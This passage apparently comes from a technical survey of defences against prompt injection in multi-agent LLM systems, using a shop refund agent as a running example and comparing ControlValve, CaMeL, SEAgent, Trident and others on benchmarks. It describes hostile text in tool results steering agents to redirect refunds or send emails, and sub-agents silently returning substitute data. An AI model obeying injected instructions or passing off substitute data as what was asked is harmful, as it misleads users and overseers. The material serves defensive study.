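The refund agent may act on a planted rule before anyone finds and deletes it. Other defences are designed on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes reach a model, and they limit what the model can do afterwards. Before any untrusted content enters the run, a developer, or a model that has seen only trusted input, decides which steps may follow which. Ordinary code then blocks every other step, whatever reason the model gives for it.

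In conventional software, this property is called control-flow integrity. For agents, the flow is the sequence of tool calls and transfers.

The shop must first decide whose input to trust. Many of these defences trust the user and distrust what tools return. *Trident* (2026), covered below, makes this assumption explicit. It suits an assistant working for its owner, but the shop's users are strangers asking for refunds. The shop should therefore derive the permitted steps from its own refund procedure and treat the customer's message as data.

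### The permitted steps for one refund

| Step just completed | What may follow | Rule for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message arrives | Look up order | The order is on this customer's account |
| Look up order | Transfer to refund agent, or reply | The customer has paid for the order |
| Transfer | Check policy and fetch shipping record, in either order | Both concern the same order |
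| Both checks | Issue refund, or reply | The policy allows it, the amount is the order total, and the money goes to the original card |
| Issue refund | Send email, or reply | The payment service has confirmed, and the email goes to the address on the account |
| Send email | Reply | None |

Suppose text in the carrier's record leads the refund agent to request an email right after the two checks. The agent has the email tool, but the runtime allows an email only after a confirmed refund, so it refuses the call.

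If the text instead leads the agent to refund a different card, the rule about the original card blocks the refund. The limit on step order doesn't, because a refund is a permitted next step. Neither check catches a false record, so if the carrier wrongly lists the parcel as lost, the shop pays $60.

### ControlValve

A developer can write this table by hand for five tools, but that is harder for a team of agents whose tasks vary. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) presents ControlValve, which generates the limits automatically. The researchers built it after finding that checking whether a call seems related to the user's goal isn't enough to prevent hijacking, even with an advanced model as the checker.

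ControlValve produces a control-flow graph that specifies which agent may act after which, along with rules for each agent call. A model writes the rules to fit the context, without being given examples. During the run, ControlValve requires every step to comply with both the graph and the rules.

In the shop, the graph might let the triage agent call the refund agent, but give the refund agent no route to an agent that can run programs. A rule might limit the refund agent to the order that the triage agent looked up.

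The graph sets a firmer limit than the rules, because a model's output cannot add a route between two agents if the graph has none. The rules are written by a model, so their quality depends on that model, and a rule that is too loose will allow calls it should have stopped. A wrong graph can also block a legitimate task by omitting a route the task needs.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which plans the whole job in advance. It divides the work between two models, a split that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data, and writes the plan as a program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but has no tools.

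Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the programs use a restricted form of Python and that the checks on each tool call depend on the origin of the data as well as the tool. A rule might let an agent send email but forbid it to send private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

With the shop's procedure as the trusted request, the refund program might be:

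1. Look up the order and check the refund policy.
2. Fetch the shipping record and store it without showing it to the planning model.
3. Have the quarantined model answer whether the record lists the parcel as lost.
4. If it does and the policy allows a refund, pay the order total to the original card and send the email.
5. Otherwise, tell the customer that the shop will investigate.

Hostile text in the shipping record could change the answer in step 3, but it couldn't add a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It calls the remaining risk "branch steering", in which the program takes a wrong branch that the plan already contains.

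*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) restricts each branch to its own list of permitted tools and destinations. If the job needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, the system asks the user for it during planning.

In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, a widely used test of injected instructions, CaMeL reduced successful attacks almost to zero while still completing many of the tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) later found gaps in CaMeL's formal guarantee. For example, CaMeL can leave a value labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

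### Fixed plans for several agents

The CaMeL defence failed to protect the notification agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* because a sub-agent treats its caller's message as a trusted request even when that message contains untrusted text. The paper proposes a repair called multi-CaMeL, in which the caller sends its instruction through one channel and any information from tools through another. The sub-agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and code rejects the instruction if any part of it depends on a tool result.

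The triage agent could delegate the refund with the instruction "Refund this order if the policy allows" and send the order number and the customer's complaint through the data channel.

The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the improvement came from two old models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any added defence, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, so this test could show little benefit for stronger models.

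On a set of industrial maintenance tasks with an orchestrator and four sub-agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models. Most of the loss therefore came from fixing each agent's plan in advance.

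In some failures, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The caller's program had already been written, and it used the substitute data.

Multi-CaMeL covers only delegation, in a tree where each sub-agent has one caller. A handoff normally passes on a mix of trusted and untrusted text, so the shop's original design would need a different solution.

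### Access control on agents and tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which doesn't need a plan. A developer labels each tool, agent and database in advance. A tool's labels show, for example, whether it reads or changes something, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy. During a run, code records how information moves between agents and tools. Before each tool call, it checks that record against standing rules and then allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

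In one example, a search agent from an unverified source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trusted and has permission to use the lock, so a check on that agent alone would allow the call. SEAgent also records where the request started. One of its rules denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even through a trusted agent.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent blocked every attack, whereas 39.1% succeeded against an undefended agent. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, it raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools, and two false alarms (5.1%) on tasks with three or more. Both occurred when the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after a Wikipedia lookup.

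The evidence for teams of agents is more limited. The smart-lock example is a case study. In the multi-agent test of ordinary work, a model simulated the tools, so the test ran without labels or policy enforcement. SEAgent did about as well as the undefended team on travel tasks and better on mortgage tasks, but the test couldn't measure how much useful work the rules would block.

One of SEAgent's default rules would block all of the shop's refunds. It denies any path from an untrusted outside source, such as the carrier's record, to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change, such as a refund. The shop could label the carrier as trusted, but then any hostile text in its records would count as trusted too. If the rule required approval instead, a supervisor would have to approve every refund. CaMeL's yes-or-no question is narrower, because it lets one fact from the record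 affect the payment without requiring the shop to trust the rest.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a cruder limit, under which an agent loses risky tools such as payment the first time it reads untrusted content and can regain them only in a new session. The refund agent would lose its refund tool as soon as it fetched the shipping record.

| Design | Where the limits come from | A call nobody anticipated |
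|---|---|---|
| ControlValve | The system generates a graph for the team and rules for each agent call | The runtime refuses it if the graph has no such route |
| CaMeL | A model writes a program for each request | It can't occur, because only the program makes calls |
| SEAgent | A developer sets labels and standing rules | It goes ahead unless a rule matches |

SEAgent therefore leaves an agent more freedom, but a missing rule is more dangerous than a missing step in a plan. All three designs work only when the action is visible to them. *guardscope* (2026) cites evidence that checks on tool calls can miss actions that reach the operating system indirectly. A forgotten shell tool causes the same problem for SoundGate.

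### A surprise that the plan can't handle

Suppose the carrier's record for order 1182 shows that the parcel was relabelled and gives a new tracking number, but doesn't list the parcel as lost or delivered. A person would look up the new number. The shop permits the agent only one shipping lookup, followed by a refund or a reply, so the agent can only tell the customer that the shop will investigate. A developer could add a second lookup, but only after thinking of this case.

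*AgentDyn* has 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and include at least one helpful instruction in untrusted third-party text, such as a request to log in before checkout. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. By *AgentDyn*'s count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this sort of replanning, so a defence could do well on AgentDojo just by holding the agent to its first plan.

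In *AgentDyn*'s tests, mostly of models that are now old, agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan. Two filters designed to detect hostile instructions reduced task completion even further, to close to zero, because they failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

Debugging has the same difficulty, since each patch changes what the next failure looks like, as *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out.

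### Replanning from a few permitted answers

*Trident* lets untrusted data change the plan, but only through short answers with a fixed set of possible values. One model reads the raw text and answers questions from the planning model, which never reads the text itself. A third model writes the task's rules from trusted input. Code checks the output of all three models.

In the tracking example, the planner could query the record's status and receive only one of four answers: lost, delivered, in transit or relabelled. The new tracking number would stay hidden from the planner, which could pass a label for it to the shipping lookup.

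The system charges for each answer according to how much it could influence the plan. An answer with k possible values costs log₂ k bits, so the question about four statuses costs 2. A reply that reveals whether a query or call succeeded can cost another bit. If the budgets for answers and for this feedback are β and σ, hostile text can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions, with the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the random choices held fixed. With budgets of 2 and 1, the limit is eight sequences. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer.

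Useful tasks need much larger budgets. In *Trident*'s tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow about 17 million sequences, and one wrong bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it. The budgets in the main tests were high enough never to run out, so the protection came from the rules, human review and hiding the text.

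The rules can leave some values blank for the system to fill in later from trusted records. Suppose the carrier offers to redeliver the kettle for $8. A rule could permit one payment of up to $10 to the account listed for the carrier in the shop's own records. The carrier's message could then lead to a payment, but couldn't change which account receives it. Without such a rule, *Trident* would ask the supervisor to approve that exact payment once, provided it fell within permanent limits that neither the agent nor the supervisor can change.

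### How far safety and usefulness conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that the safety and functionality of multi-agent systems "fundamentally conflict". *Trident* presents a benchmark that gives some reason to doubt this, in which 43 of the 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. It compares its own system with CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. FIDES hides untrusted values from its planner and can ask the user to approve calls that break its rules. Progent has a model write rules for the agent and revise them as tool results arrive.

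The table shows the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task, and the share in which the attack succeeded. For systems that ask a user for approval, the attack figures assume that the user approves every request.

| Defence | GPT-4.1, tasks completed | GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded | Sonnet 4.5, tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
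| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 7.0% |
| *Trident* | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

The researchers chose older models on purpose, because the newest ones resist the injections in such tests.

A completely fixed plan conflicts with these tasks. CaMeL finished only 116 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 others, its data rules blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker.

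Limited replanning recovered much of the lost work, but with GPT-4.1 and no attack, *Trident* still completed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. It also cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, several times as much as the undefended agent. In a small test with a coordinator and several specialist agents, *Trident* reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 1.1% and raised completion of attacked tasks from 45.6% to 55.6%.

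Some of the remaining loss looks like ordinary model error. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text it wasn't allowed to read. In 45, a model made a wrong choice, gave a wrong answer or stopped early. Stronger models might make fewer of these mistakes, which would fit the smaller losses the strongest models had with multi-CaMeL.

The claim of a fundamental conflict is most convincing when a user leaves the choice of actions to the untrusted content. If a user writes "do what this email asks", no rule can always separate the sender's real request from one an attacker has added. On 18 tasks of this kind, *Trident* completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model.

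Human approval helps with those cases, and FIDES with approvals did better than *Trident* on Sonnet 4.5. But in 90% of those runs, FIDES's planner had read text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's review was the only check. No attack succeeded against either system if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but a real user would miss some of those requests.

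*Trident* asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 6% to 9% of the requests showed the attacker's action. Even if every run were attacked, a supervisor would see at least ten harmless requests for each hostile one. Where attacks are rare, the supervisor might approve hundreds in a row. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without approval. It reports that an agent which planned around its security rules, and could ask users for more than simple approval, increased that share without completing fewer tasks.

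*APPA* (2026) makes refusals more helpful by including possible remedies, such as a step that must come first, so the agent can try them before involving a person. *ActGuard* (2026) is more permissive. It predicts which tools are likely to come next and uses the prediction to audit the agent's choice, but it doesn't refuse a tool just because it wasn't predicted.

Another defence is to train the model and leave the plan open. *SecPO* (2026) trained a Qwen model to resist injections, and the model completed 43 of *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks, the same number as before training. In one task, it found that a customer's new running shoes had a low rating and correctly bought a better pair within her budget. This approach avoids the drawbacks of a fixed plan, but the protection depends on the model's behaviour, and nothing outside the model blocks a bad payment.

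The shop's refunds are fairly easy to protect because the money should always go back to a card already on file, and most surprises require only another lookup. The shop can let the agent repeat lookups freely while code enforces fixed rules for the refund and the email. The supervisor would then decide only unusual cases, such as whether to pay $8 to have the kettle redelivered.
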